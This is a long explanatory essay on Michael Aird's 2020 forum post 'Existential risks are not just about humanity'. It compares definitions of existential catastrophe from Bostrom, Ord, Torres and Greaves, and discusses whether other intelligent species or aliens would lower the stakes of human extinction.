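# Michael Aird's "Existential risks are not just about humanity" (2020)

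## The post and the definitions it starts from

An existential risk is a threat to the whole future of humanity. A nuclear war that nobody survives would be the clearest example, but researchers also use the term for a permanent collapse of civilisation or a terrible world order that never ends. Most writing on the subject is about how likely these outcomes are and how to prevent them, but some addresses the more basic question of whose future is at stake. "Humanity" might mean only the biological species *Homo sapiens*, or it might also include whatever people become or create.

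Michael Aird took up that question in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a short post he published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2020 under the username MichaelA. The forum serves a movement whose members try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Aird wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk. It belongs to a series he was planning about *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that had come out the month before. Aird warns at the top that he is analysing existing ideas more than proposing new ones.

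Aird's thesis is that an existential catastrophe destroys the potential of humanity or its "descendants" to create whatever turns out to be valuable, which may include much besides human wellbeing. It does not necessarily destroy all potential for value in the universe, because beings unrelated to humanity might create value (or the opposite) in humanity's absence.

Aird ultimately keeps Ord's wording of the definition but reads "humanity" broadly. He considers an older phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "Earth-originating intelligent life", but rejects it because it would also cover species that arose on Earth independently of humans. Aird doesn't mention AI in the post, so anything it implies about artificial minds has to be inferred from its definitions.

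According to Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, the notes to a 2023 podcast interview, Aird was a teacher and a stand-up comedian before he did "macrostrategy" research (roughly, research on the biggest questions about humanity's long-run course) for Convergence Analysis, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then moved to the think tank Rethink Priorities, where he worked on nuclear risk and later co-led a team on AI governance. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy lists him as its AI Program Director on its staff page *Michael Aird*.

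The post drew little response. A mirror of the forum from the end of December 2025 shows it with 36 points, the forum's tally of votes. The page showed no comments in January 2026, and none appear in a copy from July 2026. A database of existential risk estimates that Aird had posted two weeks earlier reached 130 points.

### Bostrom's two definitions

Aird believes that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in its present sense. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

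Bostrom's formal definition describes a risk with an adverse outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers cases where a civilisation survives but loses nearly all of its potential. Bostrom likewise uses "terminal" for more than death when he writes about a single person, and his examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison.

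In the same paper he divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names partly taken from T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. A bang is extinction in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with intellect, physical capacity and lifespan greatly enhanced by technology. A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman civilisation that gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. So as early as 2002, Bostrom counted a future in which people stay as they are for ever as an existential disaster. Not everyone would share that judgement, which relies on a broad reading of the word "potential".

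Bostrom acknowledges that his definition of bangs also rests on the value judgement that being alive is no worse than not existing. If it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, Bostrom thinks collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster.

The version that most people now quote comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a paper in *Global Policy* that Aird cites as 2012. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. By adding "premature", Bostrom allows that intelligent life could end late enough for its end not to be a catastrophe. By adding "desirable", he makes explicit that he means the potential for something good. A civilisation that could build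 and expand enormously, but had no prospect of doing anything worthwhile, would have lost what he cares about.

He also replaced the four old categories with new ones defined in terms of "technological maturity". By this he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good or because progress levels off far too low.
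- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there, but the result is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

### Ord's definition, and why it names humanity

Ord's much shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. He sorts the catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes fixed: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

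As far as Aird can tell, Bostrom does not say exactly what potential is. Ord leaves open how the set of possible futures determines it, which he calls "a deliberate choice". Aird notes that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had discussed another approach in 2015, which defines existential catastrophe by expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) and does not use the word "potential". In *The Precipice*, Ord keeps the word but explains it only loosely, as a matter of what humanity can achieve through everyone's combined actions.

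Ord's definition names "humanity", whereas Bostrom had avoided naming the species. In a passage that Aird quotes at length, Ord answers the obvious complaint that this sounds parochial. He does not think that only humans count, and says that the environment, other animals, successors to *Homo sapiens* and creatures elsewhere in the cosmos may all matter. He names humans because they are "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons". People can look at the world, argue about what would be best, and then do it. If humanity fails, Ord writes, this "upwards force" vanishes from the world.

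The argument rests on a distinction between beings that matter and beings that can act on what matters, which philosophers call moral agents. Even if a pig's suffering counts for exactly as much as the same suffering in a person, pigs can't act on moral reasons to end factory farming. For pigs to have a better future, some moral agent has to want it for them and bring it about. On Ord's view, then, the loss of humanity is partly a loss to everything humanity might have protected, and the value of human actions depends partly on their effects on non-humans.

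Ord names humans because they are moral agents, so it makes sense that his definition extends beyond our species. If humanity should "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants readers to count them as "humanity" too. To qualify, these beings must be moral agents and must come from us. Creatures that could feel but not weigh reasons would not count under this wording, although their welfare could still be part of the value at stake.

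### Risk, catastrophe, extinction

On 24 April 2020, four days before the main post, Aird published a companion piece, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, also for Convergence Analysis. It deals with confusions he calls arguably obvious but often overlooked.

One distinction is between the risk and the catastrophe. An existential risk is the risk that an existential catastrophe will occur, not the catastrophe itself. People often confuse the two, and Aird gives a published example. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, modelling pandemics that might start from a certain kind of research, assume that each one has a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". As Beard and colleagues pointed out, it is unclear what this means. It may mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would wipe out humanity. Read literally, though, it is the chance that a pandemic creates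 some *risk* of extinction, and surely any global pandemic creates at least a tiny one. A reader who takes the number at face value could badly misjudge the danger.

The distinction between risk and catastrophe also explains a case in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because a risk depends on what people had reason to believe at the time.

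Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, though Aird thinks it is perhaps the most likely kind. He advises anyone who means extinction to write "extinction". Global catastrophic risk is a wider idea than existential risk. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković use the term loosely for anything that might seriously damage human wellbeing across the world. A pandemic that killed half of all people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt and civilisation went on to flourish. Bostrom says the same of a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. He calls such events "extremely horrible", but humanity could eventually recover from them. Because the damage must be permanent to count as existential, the vocabulary can sound callous to someone meeting it for the first time.

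Ord includes cases where the destruction of potential is nearly complete, such as a permanent collapse in which a few minor kinds of flourishing remain, or some remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague but says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Aird agrees but worries that Ord's one-line definition does not convey this, since a reader could take "destruction" to mean total destruction. He is inclined to write "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential".

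The change matters most for middling losses. If some event permanently removed a third of everything humanity could have achieved, the loss would be immense, quite possibly worse than anything in history, but on Aird's reading of both Bostrom and Ord it would not be an existential catastrophe. He would call it a "non-existential trajectory change", and he adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. The new wording cannot settle borderline cases, because potential has no agreed measure and so nobody can say what a third or nine-tenths of humanity's potential amounts to. One commenter on the companion piece doubted that four extra words were worth adding to a short, good definition. In the main post, Aird recommends Ord's sentence as it stands and puts his preference for "the vast majority" in a footnote.

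The other nuance in the companion piece is that an existential catastrophe need not look like one when it happens. The definition doesn't require a dramatic event, though discussions tend to feature them, such as a nuclear war and the winter after it, or an engineered pathogen. Ord worries less that climate change would end humanity this century than that present actions might all but lock in a later disaster. In that case the existential catastrophe happens now, when humanity's potential is lost, even if the worst effects are generations away. Ord dates his own estimates the same way, so his chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is the chance that the point of no return falls within that period.

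A catastrophe might even involve no visible damage. If humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, anything that permanently froze the present state of affairs would count as a catastrophe. Ord's example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He concedes that the word "catastrophe" seems strange here, and compares the decision to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may take away the child's prospects.

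Ord also describes a "desired dystopia", a bad permanent state that people want. People might never recognise some key form of harm and so perpetuate it, settle for ever on a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines incapable of feeling. Aird adds a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world goes badly wrong without any one moment when people agree that it has. Christiano does not call this an existential catastrophe, but Aird thinks it would count as one.

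## Whose potential counts, and why Aird chose his wording

The potential that an existential catastrophe destroys could be that of the species *Homo sapiens*, all intelligent life that comes from Earth, humanity together with its "descendants", or the universe as a whole. The choice often makes little difference, since a war that killed everyone and left the Earth sterile would be a disaster on almost any reading. It matters when one kind of being takes over from another.

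### The human species

The advantage of the species is that biologists can agree on whether it still exists, whatever they think human life is worth. *Homo sapiens* is extinct once the last human dies. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, contrasts this objective test with Bostrom's 2002 definition, which Torres considers "thoroughly normative". If a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees, it would be unclear whether intelligent life had survived. Chimps do badly on IQ tests, but it would be odd to call them unintelligent. "Potential" is even harder to judge. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, might measure it by growth in wealth and intelligence, while an anarcho-primitivist might think that life will reach its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Torres doesn't believe that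 any fact could settle the dispute.

Bostrom had dealt with part of this two years earlier. In a note to his 2013 paper, he explains "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which rules out chimpanzees, at least as they are now. He also points out that two of his four classes, human extinction and permanent stagnation, use purely descriptive criteria. The other two, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, need a value judgement. Torres is still right about the potential for *desirable* development, because somebody has to decide what is desirable.

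Torres also describes a worse problem with the species definition. Over millions of years, natural selection could turn humans into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species, which Torres names *Gedanken experimentus*. This would be a wonderful outcome, but *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, so it would be an existential catastrophe under the species definition. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

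Many people would still feel that a future without human beings lacked something. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues for keeping humans in the definition, though she doesn't think their survival alone is enough. In one of her examples, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on living, but without complex language, art or science, and she would say humanity has ended. She says the same of a world where a catastrophe leaves a few survivors who can never rebuild, and of one where every life is wretched.

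If abilities and achievements matter so much, perhaps humanity consists only of them, and conscious machines with a rich culture could carry it on after the last human died. Finneron-Burns resists this with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos who makes art and discoveries, but it can matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, a future in which intelligent life continues without humans is no better than human extinction.

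This explains why someone might care about the species, but it won't persuade anyone who wants an impartial account of what is at stake. It also seems to imply that humanity would end when *Gedanken experimentus* arrived. Finneron-Burns could fairly reply that not every extinction is lamentable, but then "the end of humanity" would no longer refer only to disasters.

### Earth-originating intelligent life

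Bostrom leaves the human species out of his definition because he sees no reason to think biologists' categories track what people have reason to value. If humans changed so much, through evolution or technology, that they could no longer interbreed with people alive today, the change might be very desirable. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) had earlier written that a species can go extinct by turning into something else or by dying out without any meaningful continuation. The end of *Homo sapiens* might be no disaster, he wrote, if new forms of intelligent life carried on and expanded "what we valued in old biological humanity".

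Torres has a counterexample to this as well. Suppose researchers upload a religious extremist's mind, copying it from a brain to a computer. The mind copies itself into a society of extremists, who make themselves vastly more intelligent. They destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived with excellent prospects, so on Bostrom's 2002 wording no existential catastrophe has occurred (at least if potential means what transhumanists take it to mean). This is the Problem of Bad Extinction. Torres notes that Bostrom himself counts this sort of outcome as an existential risk.

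To repair the definition, Torres tentatively suggests that it should cover the present population and any future population "that we care about", or would care about if we knew of it. This gives the right verdict on both stories, but only because it presupposes a judgment about which populations are worth caring about. Two people who disagree about whether the uploads are worth caring about will also disagree about whether a catastrophe has occurred, so the definition loses the objectivity that made the species an attractive criterion.

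### Aird's argument

Aird's post for Convergence Analysis starts from the passage in which Ord explains why he refers to humanity. Aird draws both points of his thesis from that passage, namely that the potential at stake is for anything of value, and that it belongs to humanity's "descendants" as well as to *Homo sapiens*. He borrowed the word "descendants" from Ord, who writes "humanity (or our descendants)" late in *The Precipice*.

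Aird tries out a definition that makes both points explicit, in which an existential catastrophe destroys the long-term potential of humanity, or of its "descendants", to "cause morally valuable outcomes". He doesn't recommend adopting it, because it is longer than Ord's sentence and may sound weirder and have less emotional force.

The Problem of Bad Extinction still applies to the longer definition. The extremist uploads came from humanity, so if they are moral agents and their happy civilisation has value, the potential of humanity's "descendants" is intact. In a note to his companion piece for Convergence Analysis, Aird assumes that "extinction" excludes cases where a "descendant" replaces humanity and "we'd be happy to be replaced by" it. This assumption is close to Torres's repair and requires the same judgement about which successors are welcome.

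Aird then considers a much simpler definition, by which an existential catastrophe destroys the universe's long-term potential for value. There is a good case for this definition, because from an impartial standpoint a happy alien civilisation is worth as much as an equally happy human one. Someone who no longer cares whether the beings who enjoy the future are human might ask why those beings need any connection to humans.

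Aird rejects it because moral agents might exist that owe nothing to humanity. He sees three ways this could happen:

- Humanity dies out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth.
- Humanity leaves Earth for good while the planet is still habitable, and a new intelligent species evolves there.
- Extraterrestrial moral agents exist already, or will exist later.

He calls all this highly speculative, but a definition can run into trouble over a mere possibility.

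The two cases on Earth are also why Aird avoids Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", though he says so only in a parenthesis. If raccoons evolved into a technological civilisation thirty million years after the last human died, the phrase, read literally, would include them, and the death of every human would be only a long gap in the history of such life. If humans had left Earth instead of dying out, the phrase would group together two civilisations that might never have met. "Humanity or its 'descendants'" excludes the raccoons because humanity did not evolve into them or create them.

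Bostrom also seems to want to leave out any new intelligent species that evolves on Earth after humans die out, but his 2013 paper defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. In the same paper, he imagines a new intelligent species evolving to fill the niche "vacated by an extinct humanity". If that species is intelligent in his sense, it counts as humanity by his definition, and humanity isn't extinct. He clearly doesn't mean that. He argues that such a species is far from certain to appear, especially if the great apes die out with us, and that it might lack the qualities we have reason to value, and he counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe anyway. In a 2009 note that Aird quotes, Bostrom says more directly that the fate of a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". One could read "Earth-originating intelligent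 life" as meaning the intelligent life that is here now and whatever comes from it. Aird's phrase "humanity or its 'descendants'" already means that, so it fits Bostrom's intentions better than Bostrom's own wording does.

If independent moral agents are possible, the universe-wide definition has two strange results. First, humanity and all its "descendants" could lose all their potential without an existential catastrophe, because enough potential might remain elsewhere. Second, whether their loss counted as an existential catastrophe would depend partly on how likely such agents are and what they would do with "our part" of the universe.

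Aird admits that Ord's definition, as he reads it, also has strange results, which mirror these. An existential catastrophe might turn out not to be overwhelmingly bad, or perhaps not bad at all, if others made good use of what humanity left behind. It could also be worse than people would naively expect if they did harm. So the same unknowns that affect whether something is an existential catastrophe under the universe-wide definition affect how bad the catastrophe is under Ord's.

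Aird accepts the oddities in Ord's version partly to stay consistent with established definitions and partly to avoid the other pair of oddities. These reasons are modest, and he might have added that his choice makes the concept easier to use. A historian in the far future could establish that humanity had lost its potential without first searching the galaxy for aliens, and could consider later how much the loss mattered.

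Aird also had a precedent that he doesn't mention. Directly before a passage that Aird quotes, Bostrom writes that being "all-things-considered bad" is not part of the definition of existential catastrophe, although most such catastrophes probably are bad. He later describes one that would be beneficial because it prevents a worse existential catastrophe that was otherwise certain. Bostrom discusses the universe-wide idea separately, in a note on risks of "cosmic scope", which would destroy the potential to produce intelligent or self-aware beings across the whole region of the universe that our future could affect. He treats these as an extreme subclass and doesn't explore them.

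### Greaves's definitions

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, builds up a definition in stages and reaches a slightly different result. The working paper appeared in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024. Greaves starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults with this definition. Humanity has to end some day, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. And it would not be a catastrophe if humans were replaced by another kind of being with the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that make humans special.

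Greaves also rejects "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", because people might settle other planets before Earth becomes uninhabitable. She thinks the end of life from Earth should count even if some unrelated alien civilisation survives, since she is interested in the absolute loss, "not the proportion of value lost in some grand cosmic sense". She therefore arrives at the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

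Her remark about proportions is a better argument against the universe-wide definition than Aird's appeal to consistency. If astronomers found a thriving civilisation in another galaxy, humanity's future would become a smaller share of the total, but its destruction would be just as great a loss as before.

Greaves differs from Aird on the raccoons, though. She explicitly allows the replacement to come from a competitor species that humans did not create. She also regards Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, so she doesn't address the difference that led Aird to choose his wording.

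A definition limited to extinction would leave out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, so Greaves broadens it to any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This excludes anything that would happen regardless, such as the pleasures of aliens who never meet us.

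She prefers to work with expected value. If only actual results counted, helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and one of them became a permanent dictator. The loss must also come from what the event causes. When people discover that the dictatorship they live under is unbreakable, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe was the takeover. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

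E(now) − E(after C) > α × [E(now) − E(after X)]

where E is the expected value of the future, X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. Her final version also requires the loss to be permanent.

She thinks talk of "potential" comes to the same thing when properly understood. The obvious alternative, equating potential with the best future that is still possible, would miss some existential catastrophes. If a global dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, the best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, although the takeover was surely an existential catastrophe.

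### The definitions compared on an example

Some invented numbers show where the definitions disagree. Let a future with humanity be worth 100. Humanity then dies out and leaves no "descendants", and newcomers may or may not use the resources it would have used. The loss is 100 minus the newcomers' expected contribution:

- With probability 0.1, newcomers create a future worth 60. Their expected contribution is 6 and the loss is 94.
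- With probability 0.9, they create a future worth 90. They contribute 81 and the loss is 19.
- With probability 0.5, they create a future worth minus 40, perhaps because they are cruel. They contribute minus 20, so the loss is 120.

If there are also unrelated aliens elsewhere whose future is worth 900 whatever happens to us, the whole universe's future is worth 1,000, and humanity's 100 is a tenth of it. The table treats potential as expected value. A threshold of 50% gives the same answers as one of 90%.

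| Whose potential counts | Loss of 94 | Loss of 19 | Loss of 120 | With the aliens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | no change |
| Earth-originating intelligent life, newcomers from space | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | no change |
| Earth-originating intelligent life read literally, newcomers from Earth | catastrophe | not one | catastrophe | no change |
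| Humanity or its "descendants" | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | no change |
| The universe | catastrophe | not one | catastrophe | never a catastrophe |
| Humanity's future as Greaves measures it | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe | no change |

The last column counts heavily against the universe-wide definition. With the aliens present, the three losses shrink to 9.4%, 1.9% and 12% of the total, so even the case with cruel newcomers is no longer an existential catastrophe. The loss of 19 is awkward for Aird, because his wording makes it an existential catastrophe even though the newcomers are expected to replace four-fifths of the value. The species and "descendants" definitions give the same results only because humanity dies out in every case. If humanity evolved into *Gedanken experimentus* instead, nothing of value need be lost, and the change would be a catastrophe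 only under the species definition.

Greaves's measure handles the aliens well. With them, the universe is worth 1,000, and human extinction in the first case reduces that to 906, so humanity's future is worth 94, the same as without them. The measure also gives the size of the loss directly, as 94, 19 or 120.

The newcomers still affect the result, however. If extinction sets the scale, extinction always destroys 100% of humanity's future, even when that future is worth only 19. The scale also affects other disasters. Suppose a permanent dictatorship lowers the value of the future from 100 to 80, and no newcomers get a chance because humans are still around. If humanity's future is worth 94, the dictatorship destroys about a fifth of it and is not an existential catastrophe. If humanity's future is worth 19, the same dictatorship destroys more than all of it and is an existential catastrophe.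 Whether the dictatorship counts therefore depends on what raccoons would have done after an extinction that never happened. Aird disliked a very similar dependence in the universe-wide definition.

Greaves says that "humanity" should generally stand for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life, which causes a further difficulty. If the newcomers are raccoons, their achievements are part of humanity's future on this reading, but the calculation above subtracts them. If they were included instead, the loss of 19 would become a loss of 19%, and human extinction would no longer be an existential catastrophe.

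The formula fails altogether if the newcomers would do better than us. Say they are certain to arrive and to create a future worth 110. Humanity's future is then worth minus 10, and with a threshold of 50% an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than minus 5. An event that changes nothing would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and human extinction would not. Greaves avoids such cases by assuming that premature extinction is enormously bad, and she says that anyone who denies this will need a different benchmark. For people who think extinction might be good because humans harm animals, she suggests counting only the intrinsic value of the human lives lost. Similarly, counting only what humanity and its "descendants" would achieve would solve the problem here, because humanity's future would be worth 100 whatever the newcomers did. Aird already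 reads Ord this way.

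## Whether other intelligent life lowers the stakes of human extinction

Aird grants that, in theory, independent moral agents could make an existential catastrophe less bad or worse. In practice, he thinks this should not substantially change how strongly people value reducing existential risk. He lists three reasons without arguing for them: how likely such agents are, the uncertainty about whether their actions would be good or bad, and the "seemingly far greater decision-relevance of other considerations". Other writers have worked on all three, and some disagree with him.

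### A second chance on Earth

A contributor who had been talking to Ord made the opposing case in 2020, in their first post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many people fear extinction mainly because it could rule out a "grand future" of expansion through the galaxy. The contributor objected that another species might achieve that future if humans don't, so the important risk is that a disaster rules it out for every species. That can be much less likely than a disaster that causes human extinction.

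The post compares two disasters. In one, an engineered pathogen kills 99% of humans and leaves other species alone. In the other, an asteroid 15 km across kills just as many people, along with every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kg. The author assumes that humanity dies out in both cases, and that over the next century the pathogen has a 1% chance of happening and the asteroid 0.01%. The chance that intelligent life never evolves again is 70% after the pathogen and 95% after the asteroid.

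- **Pathogen:** 1% × 70% = 0.7%
- **Asteroid:** 0.01% × 95% = 0.0095%

The pathogen is 100 times as serious as the asteroid if only humans count, and about 74 times as serious if a later species counts equally. Including that species therefore lowers the ratio by only about a quarter. The post originally gave the asteroid figure as 0.095%, which made the second ratio about 7, until a commenter spotted the mistake.

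Aird also sketched a model in which N is the time life on Earth still needs to reach "existential security", where it no longer faces serious existential risk, and T is the time the Earth remains habitable, which the post puts at 600 million years. T falls by one every century. Disasters strike at random, and each either adds to N or ends the process for good. The grand future happens if N reaches zero before T does. In this model, human extinction counts as a very long delay. If intelligence took a million years to return, that would use up a six-hundredth of the available time, whereas a hundred million years would use up a sixth. Aird gave no probabilities for the model but concluded that climate change and nuclear war might deserve more weight relative to pandemics, because they harm more other species.

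One commenter objected that losing 99% of people would leave 78 million, more than the Roman Empire had, and that the survivors would probably rebuild. Aird conceded this. The same commenter thought that if a disease did kill everyone, chimpanzees would be well placed to develop as humans did. Another commenter was doubtful, since humans took 4.6 billion years to appear and perhaps half a billion years remain. Aird replied that evolution wouldn't have to start from scratch, and that humans appeared only 65 million years after the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs.

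Aird pointed out in the comments that the post treated Ord's probabilities of existential catastrophe as probabilities of extinction. The post's author admitted conflating the two. Aird thought the argument survived, but the difference may limit where it applies. Humans still exist in a permanent dystopia, and the post's author expected that a totalitarian regime would probably prevent other intelligent life from evolving. Aird found this plausible but could also imagine exceptions, such as people choosing to stay on Earth as its caretakers, never expanding into space but leaving other species free to evolve.

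### Whether the newcomers would do any good

Aird's main objection was that the post seemed to value a later species' future as much as ours. If Alice thinks such a species would do things as valuable as humans would, and Bob thinks they would be 10% as valuable, they will disagree about how much worse it is to destroy all potential intelligent life than to destroy only humanity.

The author answered that nobody can tell whether the newcomers' values would be better after one disaster than after another, so those values shouldn't affect how we compare disasters. Aird accepted the premise but rightly resisted the conclusion. The table applies different valuations to the pathogen and the asteroid, with a human future worth 100.

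| Worth of the later species' future | Expected loss, pathogen | Expected loss, asteroid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Alice) | 0.70 | 0.0095 | 74 |
| 10 (Bob) | 0.97 | 0.00995 | 97 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| minus 50 | 1.15 | 0.01025 | 112 |

For Bob, the adjustment nearly disappears. If the newcomers would do harm, the adjustment reverses, and the pathogen becomes worse than it looked when only humans counted.

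Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to side with Bob in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an article Aird recommends. They expect that the values we would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than a civilisation of evolved octopuses or extraterrestrials. Several people who read a draft disagreed, because they imagined that their own considered values would not depend on anything specifically human. If moral truths can be discovered, as mathematical ones can, then aliens might discover them too. This part of the dispute therefore depends on metaethics.

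Brauner and Grosse-Holz then work out what a replacement civilisation would mean for people with different expectations of humanity. Let V be the value that humans would create by settling space and D the disvalue. Another civilisation settles space with probability p if humans die out. It produces a fraction a of the total V + D, and its ratio of value to disvalue is r times ours, where r is at most 1. The expected value of the world after human extinction is then

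E(extinction) = p × a(V + D) × (rV/D − 1) / (rV/D + 1)

Suppose p, a and r are all one half. An optimist who expects V = 3 and D = 1 values humanity's future at 2 and the world after extinction at 0.2. Preventing extinction therefore gains 1.8, a tenth less than if the world after extinction were worth zero. A pessimist who expects V = 1 and D = 3 values humanity's future at minus 2 and the world after extinction at minus 0.71. Human survival therefore makes things worse by 1.29 instead of 2, a reduction of more than a third. Using their own rough guesses, the authors likewise conclude that optimists should lower their estimate moderately and pessimists should move considerably towards favouring survival. Someone evenly torn between the two views should end up more in favour of preventing extinction than before.

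A later critique on the forum, written from a view that gives special weight to preventing suffering, argues that this is unlikely to persuade pessimists. Let x be how many times worse a non-human settlement of space would be than a human one. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad should still want to prevent extinction only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is one half, the newcomers must be more than twice as bad as us. In the example above, x is only 0.71 because they do everything on a smaller scale. They would also start later and reach less of space, which makes the condition harder to meet. We can judge their likely character only from our own species, which has widened its moral concern but has also built factory farms and committed genocide. The critique seems right that the argument softens pessimism without reversing it, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz also rely on other arguments.

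### Aliens as replacements

In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that if astronomers found a civilisation on a nearby planet, there would probably be billions in our galaxy, and another would take humanity's place if it died out. Anyone who cares about aliens as much as humans, and about the far future, should then conclude that humanity's survival hardly affects the total value of the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Tabarrok thinks this would no longer be true if aliens would create the future's value whether or not humanity survived, and that people should then accept riskier paths with a higher expected value instead of putting safety first.

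One argument that other intelligent life lowers the stakes of human extinction is that humanity would be a tiny share of everything valuable. That doesn't make the loss of humanity smaller, as Greaves's remark about absolute loss implies. The other argument is that aliens would use what we left behind. This does reduce the loss, but only if they get here and do something good with it.

In the comments on Tabarrok's post, William Kiely objected that a technologically advanced humanity could create far more value within our own solar system than exists on Earth now, so Parfit's ranking would probably still hold. Ryan Carey put the chance that aliens exist at 50% at most. At those odds, even perfect replacement would only halve the expected loss. A commenter, Nikola, thought aliens would matter in a different way, by limiting how far we could expand. If they exist, we might get less than 1%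 of the universe we could otherwise have had. That lowers the stakes of our survival even if the aliens' values are terrible, since they would hold the other 99% whether or not we survived.

### How improbable intelligence is

Nobody has found any aliens, and people disagree about what this means. Aird refers readers to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argue that an empty universe would be unsurprising, given how uncertain we are about each step that leads to a civilisation.

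The best-known argument that intelligence is rare comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution typically took about as long as a star lasts. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer, and that we are one of the rare cases where intelligence evolved in time. The delay would come from "hard steps", essential evolutionary changes that are unlikely to happen even once while a planet is habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, notes that a single hard step would make intelligent life very rare, even on planets with favourable conditions.

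The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so on planets where all the steps are completed in time, the last one comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. That is halfway for one step and four-fifths of the way for four. Newer models suggest that the Earth's biosphere has only 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. That would put us 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits several hard steps better than one.

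Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may be no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each looks improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but they suggest that rival lineages may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have taken the available niche and shut out the rest, as humans perhaps did to the Neanderthals.

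Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the state of the planet. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only around 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived here for only the last 9% or so of the Earth's history, and evolution was fairly quick once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their alternative works only if the rise in oxygen was likely, which is unknown. Future telescopes could test this by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on Earth-like planets.

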